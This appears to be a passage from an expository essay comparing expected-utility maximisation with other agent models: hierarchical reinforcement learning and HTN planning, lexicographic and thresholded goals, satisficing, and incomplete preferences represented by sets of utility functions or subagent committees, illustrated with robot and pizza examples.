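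Sutton and colleagues prove that switching in this way never lowers the expected reward. This is in effect a filter override that triggers exactly when a change would be an improvement. Rosie could not have such an override, but this agent can because it has already calculated the value of every option while planning.

### Hierarchical and recursive optimality

The options above came with ready-made policies. In MAXQ, a method that Dietterich (2000) set out in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, the designer only specifies when each subtask ends and how good each way of ending it is. The agent learns the rest. Dietterich distinguishes two standards that such an agent might meet:

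- A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the highest expected reward of all the policies that fit the hierarchy.
- A *recursively optimal* policy solves each subtask as well as possible on its own terms, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

The robot with a separate option for each door was hierarchically optimal. Suppose it instead has a single subtask for both doors, "leave the room", and the designer has counted both doors as equally good. The robot leaves through door A because that is quickest. The next subtask, "walk to the goal", then takes 9 steps by the shortest path from there. The robot solves both subtasks perfectly and takes 11 steps in total.

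MAXQ splits the value of calling a subtask into two terms:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a).

Here i is the larger task and a is the subtask it calls. V(a, s) is the expected reward while the subtask runs, and C(i, s, a) is the expected reward for completing the larger task afterwards. The sum is −2 + (−9) = −11 for door A and −4 + (−3) = −7 for door B. The recursively optimal policy for "leave the room" maximises only the first term, so it takes door A, where that term is −2 rather than −4.

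The robot therefore takes 6 more steps than the unrestricted optimum. It takes 2 of them because the hierarchy rules out the window, and 4 because the robot solves "leave the room" without considering what comes next. More time to think would not save any of these steps, since the robot already has the best solution to each problem in its hierarchy.

Moving the goal makes the second loss easier to see. Suppose it is now 3 steps from door A and 9 from door B.

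| | Goal 9 from A, 3 from B | Goal 3 from A, 9 from B |
|---|---|---|
| Best route through a door | Door B, 7 steps | Door A, 5 steps |
| Recursively optimal, both doors count as equally good | Door A, 11 steps | Door A, 5 steps |
| Recursively optimal, doors A and B count as −9 and −3 | Door B, 7 steps | Door B, 13 steps |

The robot in the second row uses door A both times because the subtask "leave the room" doesn't mention the goal's location. In the right-hand column, door A happens to be the correct choice, so an observer who saw only that case might think the robot had planned ahead. The robot would still use door A even if the door locked behind it and led to a 900-step detour.

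The last row shows a remedy Dietterich discusses. The designer attaches a *pseudo-reward* to each way of ending the subtask, equal to the value of what comes next. Pseudo-rewards of −9 for door A and −3 for door B favour door B. But the designer has to know those values in advance, and they change when the goal moves. Dean and Lin proposed starting with guesses, solving the problem, replacing the guesses with the values found, and repeating. They proved that this converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, though it can take as long as solving the undivided problem.

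A designer could also make the goal's location an input to the subtask. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), which uses a similar example of a room with two exits, notes that MAXQ lets designers do this selectively. The drawback is a bigger subtask. If the room has 50 squares and the goal can be in 40 places, a policy for leaving the room needs 50 entries if it ignores the goal and up to 2,000 if it doesn't. Dietterich regards this as a direct trade-off, because a subtask is easy to reuse precisely when it ignores the larger task.

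A badly specified ending for a subtask can cause much worse behaviour than a detour. Suppose the designer ends the second subtask when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the second room. The robot has just come through door A, which is much closer than the goal, so it goes back through the door. It then has to leave the first room again, and it goes back and forth forever. Dietterich describes such a loop in his own two-room maze and found such mistakes easy to make. A maximiser that lost 1 for every step would never do this if it could reach the goal.

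The expected-utility model should do better when each subtask can end in only one way. It should also do fairly well when a subtask has several possible endings but little depends on which one the agent reaches. Dietterich thinks nobody had noticed the problem before because earlier work used subtasks with a single end state.

### What an agent gains by ignoring things

Dietterich accepted these losses mainly because learning was faster. In one maze, his agent settled on a policy about ten times faster than a learner without a hierarchy. The hierarchy didn't save memory there, because almost every feature of the maze mattered. His agent stored 52,043 values, while the other learner stored fewer than 16,704. The policy his agent learned wasn't the best available either. Dietterich judged that a policy he had written by hand, which took context into account, was surely better than any recursively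 optimal one.

Ignoring information can improve an agent's results as well as its speed, at least compared with other workable designs. Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* compares two controllers for a simulated animal that must find food, escape predators, sleep and mate. Toby Tyrrell's controller weighed all these needs at every moment and could pick compromise actions that served several at once. Bryson's controller attended to one drive at a time and followed one branch of its plan, although more urgent drives could interrupt.

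Bryson scored each controller by how often the animal mated in its lifetime. Her controller did better in three of Tyrrell's four worlds (9.1 matings against 8.1 in the standard one) and worse in the fourth (11.2 against 13.4). When she made food scarcer, its lead in the standard world grew (8.2 against 4.8), but it still did worse in the fourth.

Tyrrell believed his controller was close to optimal, but neither controller computed the best possible policy, so the experiment can't show that a hierarchy beats expected-utility maximisation. Bryson had also tuned her controller's thresholds over thousands of runs. Her own explanation is that finding a good design is the main difficulty, and an agent that ignores more is easier to design. She estimated that her controller was about ten times simpler than Tyrrell's.

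### Hierarchical task networks

The agents above have rewards that rank their results. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the user instead gives the planner a task to carry out. In a report on two workshops, Bercher, Holler and colleagues describe a hierarchy among tasks as the most common form of hierarchical planning. The agent can do a *primitive* task directly but has to break down a *compound* task, and a library of *methods* lists the permitted ways of doing so. The planner replaces each compound task with the steps of one of its methods until only primitive tasks are left. If the agent can carry these out in order, they form a solution.

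A conventional planner accepts any sequence of actions that ends in the goal state, whereas a standard HTN planner accepts only sequences that its methods can produce. Suppose the robot's task is "go to the goal", and the only method is to leave by a door and then walk. Climbing through the window would get the robot there sooner, but it doesn't count as a solution. If the planner looks for the shortest solution, it finds the 7-step route through door B.

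The method library therefore contains preferences about *how* the agent does things, as well as knowledge of what works. These preferences exclude some actions, however many steps those actions would save. A maximiser that dislikes climbing as much as 4 extra steps instead weighs climbing against the other routes. With both doors unlocked, it uses door B, as the HTN robot does, because 7 is less than 5 + 4 = 9. If somebody locks door B, the maximiser climbs out, since 9 is less than door A's 11, but the HTN robot goes through door A. If somebody locks both doors, the HTN robot has no plan.

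Raising the maximiser's penalty for climbing to 10 would send it through door A as well. But if the route through door A grew to 20 steps, the maximiser would use the window again, and the HTN robot still wouldn't. The HTN robot behaves as though avoiding the window mattered more than reaching the goal. That priority may not reflect anyone's considered view, because the person who wrote the methods may not have noticed the window.

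Versions of hierarchical planning differ in how tightly a library restricts the agent. Some let the planner insert actions that no method calls for, and others break down goals instead of tasks. *A Survey on Hierarchical Planning* (2019) stresses the importance of distinguishing these versions.

### Committing before the details are known

An HTN planner can work out its whole plan before it acts. The robot in Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's *Hierarchical Task and Motion Planning in the Now* starts acting before it has worked out most of its plan in detail. It makes an abstract plan by leaving out some of the conditions its actions require, and commits to that plan. It then works out the first step in detail, carries it out, and looks at the result before working out the next step. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez reasoned that planning far ahead in detail is mostly wasted effort, because a robot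 can't predict exactly how its actions will turn out.

In one test, a simulated robot has to wash an object, A, and put it in a storage room. Its first plan has two steps, washing A and placing it in storage. Before it can pick A up and put it in the washer, it has to clear away objects B and C. After washing A, it picks A up again and only then plans the route to the storage room, where it discovers that object D is in the way. So it puts A down, moves D, and picks A up once more.

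This run takes 13 actions. Moving D before picking A up from the washer would have saved 2 of them, and a maximiser with unlimited computing power would have done so. But looking that far ahead takes a lot of computation, because the amount of search generally grows exponentially with the length of the plan. In the largest test, the robot cleaned and tidied a six-room house in 65 actions, using 169 separate plans of at most 7 steps each. With three choices at each step, there would be about 10³¹ possible sequences of 65 steps, but only about 370,000 sequences in 169 searches of 7 steps each.

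Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's planner works backwards from the goal, so each subgoal includes the conditions that later steps depend on. While the robot is moving D, for example, it has to keep A clean. This robot therefore takes some account of later steps, unlike the one that took the nearest door, but its subgoals don't fully reflect how much work those steps will take.

Committing early is safe when the steps are *serialisable*, meaning that the agent can still complete the rest however it carries out the first. The standard exception is swapping two blocks, because each block is in the other's place. In such cases the robot plans the steps together instead. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez prove that the robot will reach any achievable goal, though not that it will do so efficiently, if the set of possibilities is finite, its model of its actions is accurate, and it can eventually undo whatever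 it does.

If a household robot can undo most mistakes, treating it as a maximiser is a reasonable way to predict what it will achieve, but not the order in which it will do things. The prediction may fail completely where mistakes are permanent. In the two-door example, if the doors locked behind the robot and door A led to a dead end, a robot that committed to leaving before looking at the next step could end up trapped.

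### Context agents

The forum post *Hierarchical planning*, by Charlie Steiner, proposes a looser kind of hierarchy. Steiner's *context agent* has several small models of the world, which he calls contexts. Each is like an MDP without a reward function, but with a rule for inferring the current state from everything the agent has done and observed. Besides its contexts, the agent has:

- a starting context c₀, with a reward function R₀;
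- a set of real-world actions, such as muscle movements;
- a set of possible observations;
- a transition function T, which takes a context and an action chosen in it, and returns a new context with a reward function of its own.

In symbols, T(c, a) = (c′, R′). The agent works as follows.

1. It begins in c₀ with R₀, infers its current state, and looks for the policy with the highest reward.
2. It selects the first action of that policy.
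3. If this is not a real-world action, the agent uses T to switch to a new context and reward function, and plans again there.
4. If it is a real-world action, the agent performs it, records what it observes, and returns to c₀ and R₀.

An action such as "go to the shop" therefore has two roles. In the context where the agent chooses it, the agent treats the action as a predicted change of state, from being at home to being at the shop. Once chosen, the action sets the goal for a more detailed context, where the agent can choose actions such as "put on shoes".

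A specific context can lead back to a more general one. When the shopper's bike light fails, for example, the cycling context can lead back to the one for planning a shopping trip, now with the aim of buying batteries. So an agent might switch between contexts forever without acting. Steiner requires it to eventually reach a real-world action with probability 1, and suggests adding some randomness to break cycles.

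A context agent returns to c₀ after every real-world action, so it is less committed than a BDI agent. It has no stored intention, and keeps cycling towards the shop only if it makes the same choice again after every movement. Its past can still affect that choice, because it infers its current state from its whole history.

The two-door robot can be a context agent too. Suppose R₀ rewards it for reaching the goal in as few steps as possible, and the starting context offers only "leave the room" and "walk to the goal". When the robot chooses "leave the room", T switches it to a detailed map of the room. If the new reward function treats both doors as equally good, the robot uses door A and takes 11 steps. If the new reward function instead assigns −9 to door A and −3 to door B, the robot uses door B and takes 7 steps. R₀ is the same in both cases, so someone who knew only R₀ could not tell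 which door the robot would use.

Steiner writes that some of the agent's optimisation can be "hidden" from the starting context. Part of it is in T, which determines what "leave the room" means in practice, and part is in the detailed contexts, which include some ways of leaving and omit others, such as the window. He concludes that a context agent has goals, but in a messier way than an agent with one utility function over states of the world.

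A commenter on the post worried that this was a bit like telling an agent not to think creatively. Steiner replied that "design a new solution" could be one of the agent's actions, and that a difficult search within a single context can also produce surprises. He conceded that each reward function is valid only in its own context and isn't designed to generalise to new states. He considers this an advantage, partly because he hopes it will steer such agents away from extreme plans.

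Steiner presents context agents mainly as a way of thinking about human values, and says they would be impractical to build as described. To fill in the details of a plan as a person would, an agent would need contexts and transitions that contained a great deal of information learned from people. This is hard to reconcile with letting the agent form its own contexts from experience. A robot that learned T from people who always left by the nearest door would presumably also use the nearest door, wherever its goal was.

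## Goals ranked by priority and goals with a level that is good enough

A robot that ranks avoiding a fall above everything else has *lexicographic* preferences, meaning that a lower-ranked goal counts only when options tie on every higher-ranked goal. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. Better planning would not change the robot's ranking, but better subtasks would fix the plans of a robot that uses the nearest door wherever its goal is.

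### Why one number is not enough

Lexicographic preferences violate the continuity axiom. For the robot, no lottery between getting safely into the laboratory and falling is exactly as good as staying safely outside. A lottery with any chance of a fall is worse than staying outside, and one with no chance of a fall is better because the robot is certain to get in safely. The robot's preferences can still satisfy the other three axioms.

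The problem can arise even without lotteries. Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued utility function can represent a lexicographic order on the plane. Suppose each option is a pair of real numbers (x, y), where x measures the top goal and y measures the lower one. If a utility function u existed, u(x, 1) would be greater than u(x, 0) for every x, leaving a gap between them. The gaps for different values of x could not overlap, because every option with a higher x beats every option with a lower one. Each gap would then contain a fraction of whole numbers that no other gap contains, which is impossible because there are far fewer such fractions than real numbers.

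In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that if an agent satisfies every expected-utility axiom except continuity, its preferences can be represented by giving each outcome a list of utilities instead of a single number. The agent calculates an expected value for each place in the list. It compares options on the first value and moves to the next value only when there is a tie.

In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith gives the example of a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs would cure the disease, but they have chances of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 of killing the patient. If a death had infinite negative utility, all three drugs would have the same expected utility, and the doctor would have no reason to prefer the safest. Utilities can instead be lists of numbers, compared by their first entries and then, if those are equal, by their second. If a death is (−1, 0)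 and a headache is (0, −1), the drugs have expected utilities of (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so the doctor chooses the third.

### Imitating a ranking with a large weight

An expected-utility maximiser can imitate a strict ranking if there are finitely many outcomes and all of them are certain. The robot's lower goals are worth at most 1,200 units, with 1,000 for getting into the laboratory and 200 for unspent resources, so they can't make up for a fall that subtracts more than 1,200.

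This stops working when risks can be arbitrarily small. If a fall subtracts a million and the direct route to the laboratory saves 20 units of resources, the maximiser takes the direct route whenever the extra chance of a fall is below 20 in a million, or one in 50,000. The lexicographic robot still takes the long way round. If a fall subtracts a billion instead, the maximiser's threshold drops to one in 50 million. For any finite weight, some risk is small enough that the two robots choose differently.

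If options that differ in risk always differ by at least one in a billion, though, an expected-utility model with a weight above 1,200 billion on risk predicts every choice the lexicographic robot makes. But it can do so only with a weight that makes tiny differences in risk matter more than anything else the robot wants.

A fixed weight can't reproduce the ranking if the lower goal has no upper limit. Many people think that no number of mild headaches is as bad as a death. If every headache subtracts 1 from utility, enough of them will outweigh a death, whatever finite amount the death subtracts. One solution is to make each headache count half as much as the one before. The total then never reaches −2, so a death can be given a utility of −2. Martin Smith objects that this values different people's wellbeing differently. It also gives strange results under risk, because a 50 per cent chance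 of a death would be as bad as one certain headache.

### When the top goal never ties

A strict ranking causes trouble in practice because options almost never tie on the top goal when their results are uncertain, so the lower goals almost never affect the choice. If one route has a 0.0030 per cent chance of a fall and another has 0.0031 per cent, the robot takes the safer one, no matter how many resources the detour uses. If standing still is safest, it never sets off for the laboratory.

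Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes the same problem in ethics. Almost any act has some chance of breaking a promise the person has forgotten making. Someone who thought breaking a promise was always wrong, and accepted no risk of it, would have to regard almost every act as wrong. If the ranking applied only when the outcome was certain, it would hardly ever apply.

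The usual repair is to ignore small risks. Suppose an agent ignores any risk to its top goal below 1 per cent, and has ten opportunities to do something useful, each with an independent 0.5 per cent risk. Every act passes the test. If the agent does all ten, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 4.9 per cent. Had somebody offered the ten acts as a package, the agent would have refused it.

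Michael Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used this kind of argument against moral theories that forbid some acts whatever the consequences. Their example, also discussed in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008), is a skier about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. Shooting the skier is the only way to save them, and nobody is certain whether the skier is acting on purpose. Suppose a theory forbids shooting someone who poses a threat by accident, but permits a shot when the chance that the threat is accidental is small enough. If there are two such skiers, the theory may permit each shot but forbid firing both.

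A defender could apply the limit to the agent's total risk instead of to each act. An agent with a lifetime allowance of 1 per cent could then do two of the ten acts, for a total risk of 0.9975 per cent, but never a third. Huemer thinks this becomes absurd for long series of acts, such as criminal trials. Suppose courts convict only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is no more than one in 100,000, a thousandth of the 1 per cent limit. After a million convictions at that risk, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person is above 99.99 per cent. The rule would therefore prohibit almost any criminal justice system in a large society. If jurors counted only the risks from their own past verdicts, members of the same jury might need different standards of proof.

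Another defence applies the limit separately to each person at risk. This permits the trials, because no single defendant faces much risk of a wrongful conviction. In Huemer's counterexample, a soldier can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer destroy one of ten cities at random, killing a million innocent people. Under a limit of 10 per cent per person, the soldier must destroy a city, because each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10 per cent risk. This seems to refute the simple version of the rule, though a defender could perhaps add a limit on the number of victims.

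The risks that count as small can also change as the agent learns. In an example from Martin Smith, an act has three possible results with probabilities of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and the agent ignores anything below 0.001. If it then learns that the most likely result won't happen, the probability of the least likely one rises to 0.01, and the agent can no longer ignore it. Which risks count as small also depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. A 2 per cent chance of falling on a staircase with ten steps might be divided into ten chances of 0.2 per cent, one for each step, and an agent that ignored each of them would ignore the whole risk of falling.

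Philosophers are still looking for a better rule. Martin Smith suggests ignoring outcomes that are abnormal enough, rather than improbable enough. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) argues that each of the four leading models fails at least one of five requirements, and proposes a model that filters out some acts according to their "duty value".

Huemer would rather drop the strict ranking and give even the weightiest reason a finite weight, W, so that a chance p of violating it counts as p × W. Each of the ten acts then has a weight of 0.005W against it, and the package has about 0.049W, so it makes little difference whether the agent considers them singly or together. This agent will accept a 1.1 per cent risk if the gain is large enough, and refuse a 0.9 per cent risk if the gain is small. An agent with a 1 per cent limit will accept the 0.9 per cent risk however small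 the gain, and refuse the 1.1 per cent risk however large the gain. An observer can therefore tell the two agents apart by varying the gain.

### Learning to follow ranked goals

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues built algorithms that learn by trial and error to pursue strictly ranked goals. The agent receives a separate reward for each goal. In one family of algorithms, it estimates how much of each reward every action will bring in the long run. Apart from occasional random exploration, it then chooses an action as follows.

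1. It keeps the actions whose estimate for the top reward is within a tolerance τ of the best.
2. From these, it keeps the actions whose estimate for the next reward is within τ of the best one left.
3. It repeats this for every lower reward, and picks at random from whatever remains.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent ends up with a lexicographically optimal policy under certain conditions. For example, it must try every action in every state infinitely often, and τ must be smaller than any difference between the true values of two actions. Designers generally can't know that difference in advance. With a larger τ, the agent can lose up to τ ÷ (1 − γ) of the top-priority reward in the long run, where γ is the discount factor. If τ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the loss can reach 1, because the agent can make a small concession at every step. The ten acts at 0.5 per cent add up similarly.

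The tolerance can also lead to choices that no expected-utility maximiser would make. Suppose the robot treats risks within 1 percentage point of the lowest as equal, and then takes the fastest route. Route A is slow with a 0.2 per cent chance of a fall, route B is faster with 0.9 per cent, and route C is fastest with 1.6 per cent. With all three open, C's risk is more than 1 point above A's, so the robot takes B. If A is closed, B has the lowest risk and C is within 1 point of it, so the robot switches to C. A maximiser that strictly preferred B to C would still take B after losing a route it wasn't going to use.

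Another family of their algorithms trains the agent on a weighted sum of the rewards. When performance on a higher-priority goal falls below the level the agent has already reached, the algorithm raises that goal's weight, so nobody has to choose a large enough weight before training.

Skalse and colleagues compared both families with existing algorithms for learning under a safety constraint. One test used a grid with unsafe squares, where the agent moved in a random direction a tenth of the time. An agent from the family with separate estimates was the safest but earned no reward. This fits the worry about ties, although the agent might simply have failed to learn. Two agents from the weighted-sum family earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the other agents.

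In another test, the agents had to drive a car through a busy junction. All of them collided about as often as a car driven at random, but they still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues describe the agents with ranked goals as failing gracefully, because they improved on the second goal when the first proved too difficult. Whether this is desirable depends on the task. For example, a car that can't learn to avoid collisions perhaps shouldn't get better at driving through junctions.

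Ranking goals has a clear advantage over imposing a constraint when no option satisfies the constraint. If the limit is a 1 per cent risk and the safest route has a 3 per cent risk, no route is permitted, but an agent that ranks safety first still takes the safest one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives agents with ranked goals a firmer theoretical basis. It extends Hausner's theorem to sequences of events and derives a recursive equation for the utility of a sequence when there are two ranked goals.

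### Accepting the first option that is good enough

A satisficer also cares about some improvements and not others, but its cut-off is a level within a single goal. Simon described a house seller who regards any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. Even a maximiser needs an acceptance level if offers come one at a time and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Having such a level can therefore be rational, although it seems irrational not to care whether the price is $16,000 or $25,000.

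Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each costs c to obtain. If the best a maximiser can expect from continuing is a, one more offer would improve on it by (1 − a)² ÷ 2 on average, counting offers below a as no improvement. Searching stops being worthwhile when this equals the cost:

(1 − a)² ÷ 2 = c, so a = 1 − √(2c).

At a cost of 0.02, the optimal level is 0.8. A satisficer whose level happens to be 0.8 accepts and refuses the same offers as an expected-utility maximiser, so no one can tell the two apart from sales at that cost, however many they observe.

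If the search cost rises to 0.08 per offer, the maximiser lowers its level to 0.6. A satisficer with a fixed level stays at 0.8 and turns down offers of 0.7 that the maximiser accepts. The satisficer needs five offers on average, compared with two and a half for the maximiser. After search costs, the satisficer gets 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average, while the maximiser gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Satisficers and expected-utility maximisers also behave differently when there is a deadline. Simon showed that a seller who must sell by a certain day should accept any offer above what they can expect by waiting, and can calculate that level by working backwards from the last day. For four offers between 0 and 1 with no search costs, the levels are about 0.70, 0.63, 0.50 and finally 0. A satisficer that insists on 0.8 has a 41 per cent chance of refusing all four. However, the seller needs practically complete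 information about future offers to calculate the best levels, while the satisficer needs only its own fixed level.

The imitation fails when all the options are available at once. If offers of 0.82 and 0.97 are on the table, a maximiser takes 0.97, but a satisficer takes whichever it looks at first. Simon noted that a chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without checking for another. Predicting which mate the player will choose requires a theory of the order in which people examine moves, and Simon knew of none.

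### Levels that adapt

Simon expected the level to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall when they are hard to find, but he left the exact process open. Suppose a dealer who sells many items raises her level by 0.04 after each offer she accepts and lowers it by 0.01 after each one she refuses. If offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, she accepts a fifth of them at a level of 0.8, and the rises and falls balance. If the market weakens and offers range only from 0 to 0.5, a satisficer whose level stays at 0.8 sells nothing more. The dealer's level drifts down to around 0.4, close to the 0.36 that a maximiser would choose if each offer cost 0.02 to obtain.

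But under this rule, a rise in search costs alone does not change the dealer's level, because she still accepts a fifth of offers at 0.8. Simon suggested that the cost of getting better information could measure difficulty. Suppose, then, that each refusal lowers her level by half the cost of finding that offer. The table shows where each agent's level settles when offers range between 0 and 1, and what it earns on average after costs.

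| Cost per offer | Maximiser | Satisficer fixed at 0.8 | Satisficer that adapts to cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Level 0.90, earns 0.90 | Earns 0.875 | Level 0.94, earns 0.89 |
| 0.02 | Level 0.80, earns 0.80 | Earns 0.80 | Level 0.80, earns 0.80 |
| 0.08 | Level 0.60, earns 0.60 | Earns 0.50 | Level 0.50, earns 0.59 |

The adaptive dealer comes close to the maximiser without knowing how offers are distributed, so the expected-utility model should predict her average results well in a stable market. The model's predictions are worse just after a change. A maximiser that learns of a higher cost lowers its level before the next offer, while the dealer lowers hers only after several refusals. Two dealers in the same market may also respond differently to the same offer because one has recently had better luck.

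An agent that finds nothing satisfactory can look for new options instead of lowering the level it accepts as good enough. Simon gave students and friends a business problem with an option that promised either a very large profit or ruin. They were reluctant to choose among the listed options and tried to invent safer ones. A model that maximised over the listed options would not have predicted their search for new ones.

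### AI agents with target levels

Some reinforcement learning algorithms aim for targets instead of maxima. One that Skalse and colleagues used for comparison, AproPO, looks for a policy whose expected totals for several rewards fall inside a region that the designer specifies. It learned fairly safe behaviour when balancing a pole on a cart, but its safety and reward were both low in the grid. Another, RCPO, keeps the expected penalty below a limit and maximises everything else.

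*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines a ranking of goals with thresholds. Once a goal reaches its threshold, further improvement no longer counts, and the agent can turn to the next goal. A robot that needed only a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a fall could therefore set off for the laboratory. However, if the threshold applied to each trip separately, the risks could add up over many trips.

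It also matters whether the target applies to the average or to every possible result. An agent that needs an expected reward of 50 can meet its target with a gamble that yields 100 half the time and nothing otherwise. Under Simon's own, stricter rule, an act is acceptable only if all its possible outcomes are satisfactory. This excludes the gamble, but it has the same problem as strict rankings, because almost any act has some chance of ending badly.

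## Values that cannot be ranked against each other, and agents made of subagents

An agent with strictly ranked goals can still compare any two options, even though we can't represent its preferences by giving each option a single number. Other options seem impossible to compare. The philosopher Joseph Raz described a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong.

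### The sweetening test

Call the legal career A, the musical career B, and the legal career with a small rise in salary A+. The person prefers A+ to A, but she has no preference between B and A, or between B and A+. If she were indifferent between A and B, transitivity would require her to prefer A+ to B once the legal career was improved slightly ("sweetened"). She doesn't, so her preferences are *incomplete*. The argument dates back to at least 1958, when R. Duncan Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*.

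An observer using this test has to try a small improvement to each option, because someone who simply prefers music will also turn down A+. That person will give up a legal career for a slightly improved musical one, whereas someone with a gap may refuse both trades.

### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Forrester argues in *Epistemicism and Commensurability* that the gap isn't real. On this view, either one career is better or they are equally good, and the person just doesn't know which. This explains what people say about such choices, but it less easily explains what they do.

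Suppose she thinks it equally likely that her true utilities are 8 for law and 4 for music, or 4 for law and 8 for music. Each career then has an expected utility of 6. If the higher salary adds 0.5 in either case, A+ has an expected utility of 6.5, and an expected-utility maximiser takes it over B. She still can't say whether A+ is better than B, but she has a reason to choose it. At the original salary, she would also give up as much as 2 units of utility to find out which career suits her, since knowing would raise her expected utility from 6 to 8. If her preferences instead have a gap, there may be nothing for her to find out.

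John Broome and others think the gap comes from vagueness. "Better than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, and counting a borderline man's hairs doesn't settle whether he is bald. This view adds few assumptions, because everyone already accepts that language is vague. Broome also argued that vagueness rules out pairs of options where neither is better and the two aren't equally good, but other philosophers have found many counterexamples to a principle his argument depends on.

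Ruth Chang thinks two options can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. Yet Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. We can imagine a series of sculptors from that one up to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. Chang finds it implausible that such a small difference could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and therefore on a par. Critics dispute her premise about small differences.

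The difference between parity and incomparability matters to Chang because she thinks we can justify a choice between options on a par but not between incomparable ones. It matters less to someone who only wants to predict choices. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed that X is better than Y if rationality requires us to prefer X, and that they are on a par if rationality permits either preference. Vagueness has a similar structure, with several precise rankings and nothing to decide between them. Both ideas can naturally be modelled with more than one utility function.

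### Preferences with several utility functions

The mathematician Robert Aumann regarded completeness as perhaps the most questionable of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, even as a standard for ideal agents. His *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) showed how much of their theory holds without it. The agent still has a utility function, and if it prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has the higher expected utility. But a lottery can have a higher expected utility than another without the agent having a preference between them.

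Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, gave a representation that works in both directions by using a *set* of utility functions. The agent likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q if and only if

E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in the set,

where E_p[u] is the expected value of u under p. The agent prefers p if at least one of these inequalities is also strict, and is indifferent if all the functions give equal values. If some functions favour p and others favour q, the agent has a gap.

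We can reuse the two sets of utilities from the example, now treating them as two standards that the person accepts at once instead of two guesses about one standard.

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Law (A) | 8 | 4 |
| Law with a higher salary (A+) | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Music (B) | 4 | 8 |
| Coin flip between law and music | 6 | 6 |

A+ scores higher than A on both functions, but neither A nor A+ scores higher than B on both. The salary increase would have to add 4 units for law to match music on the second function, so an observer can measure the gap by raising the salary. The agent also has no preference between the coin flip and either career. Its preferences satisfy independence because each function ranks lotteries by expected utility.

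Caspar Hare found a puzzle in preferences like these. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the person gets law or music. Under plan X, she gets law with the higher salary on heads and music with a similar rise on tails. Under plan Y, she gets music on heads and law on tails, both without the rise. X is worth 6.5 on both functions and Y is worth 6, so this model predicts that she prefers X. Yet whichever way the coin lands, she has no preference between the outcomes of X and Y. An agent that compared the plans one coin result at a time would find no reason to choose X.

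The representation also doesn't determine what an agent does when it must choose between options it cannot rank. Amartya Sen distinguished choosing an option that is at least as good as all the others from choosing one that no other option beats. The second rule permits either career. To predict which one the person takes, an observer needs more information, such as where she started. Chang suggests that a person can commit to one of two options that are on a par, which creates a reason to stick with it. She would then behave rather like a BDI agent with an intention.

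A single utility function should still predict most of this agent's choices if all the functions in the set usually rank its options the same way. It will predict poorly when they rank the options differently.

### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth imagines an agent that prefers a pizza with either pepperoni or mushrooms to a plain one, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. Wentworth points out that a committee would behave like this if one member cared only about pepperoni, another only about mushrooms, and each could veto a swap.

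If the members' utilities are listed in that order, plain pizza is (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and both toppings (1, 1). The committee accepts a swap only if neither number falls. It will swap plain pizza for anything, and anything for a pizza with both toppings, but never pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can reproduce any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The smallest committee that can do this has one member for each *dimension* of the preference order, which here means two members.

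This is the earlier representation with one subagent for each utility function, plus the assumption that the agent stays where it is when its subagents disagree. That assumption produces two predictions.

The committee keeps the pizza it has, whether that is pepperoni or mushroom. No maximiser would refuse both swaps if swapping took no effort, but one that gets a utility of 5 from either pizza and loses 1 by switching would. We can distinguish this maximiser from the committee by improving the mushrooms. The maximiser gives up its pepperoni pizza once the mushroom pizza is worth more than 6. No improvement in the mushrooms will persuade a committee member who cares only about pepperoni, though adding a few slices of pepperoni to the mushroom pizza might.

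Its choices also depend on the path it took. Suppose a committee with a plain pizza is offered pepperoni and then mushroom. It ends up with pepperoni, but if the offers come in the opposite order, it ends up with mushroom. A maximiser that valued pepperoni at 2 and mushroom at 1 would end up with pepperoni in both cases.

Other kinds of path dependence come from *hidden state*, meaning something inside the agent that its choices change and an observer can't see. Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Two markets with identical prices may hold different portfolios, because different traders became rich along the way. The traders never vote to move from one distribution of wealth to the other. Economists say that such a market has no "representative agent", a single imaginary trader whose utility function would explain the market's behaviour.

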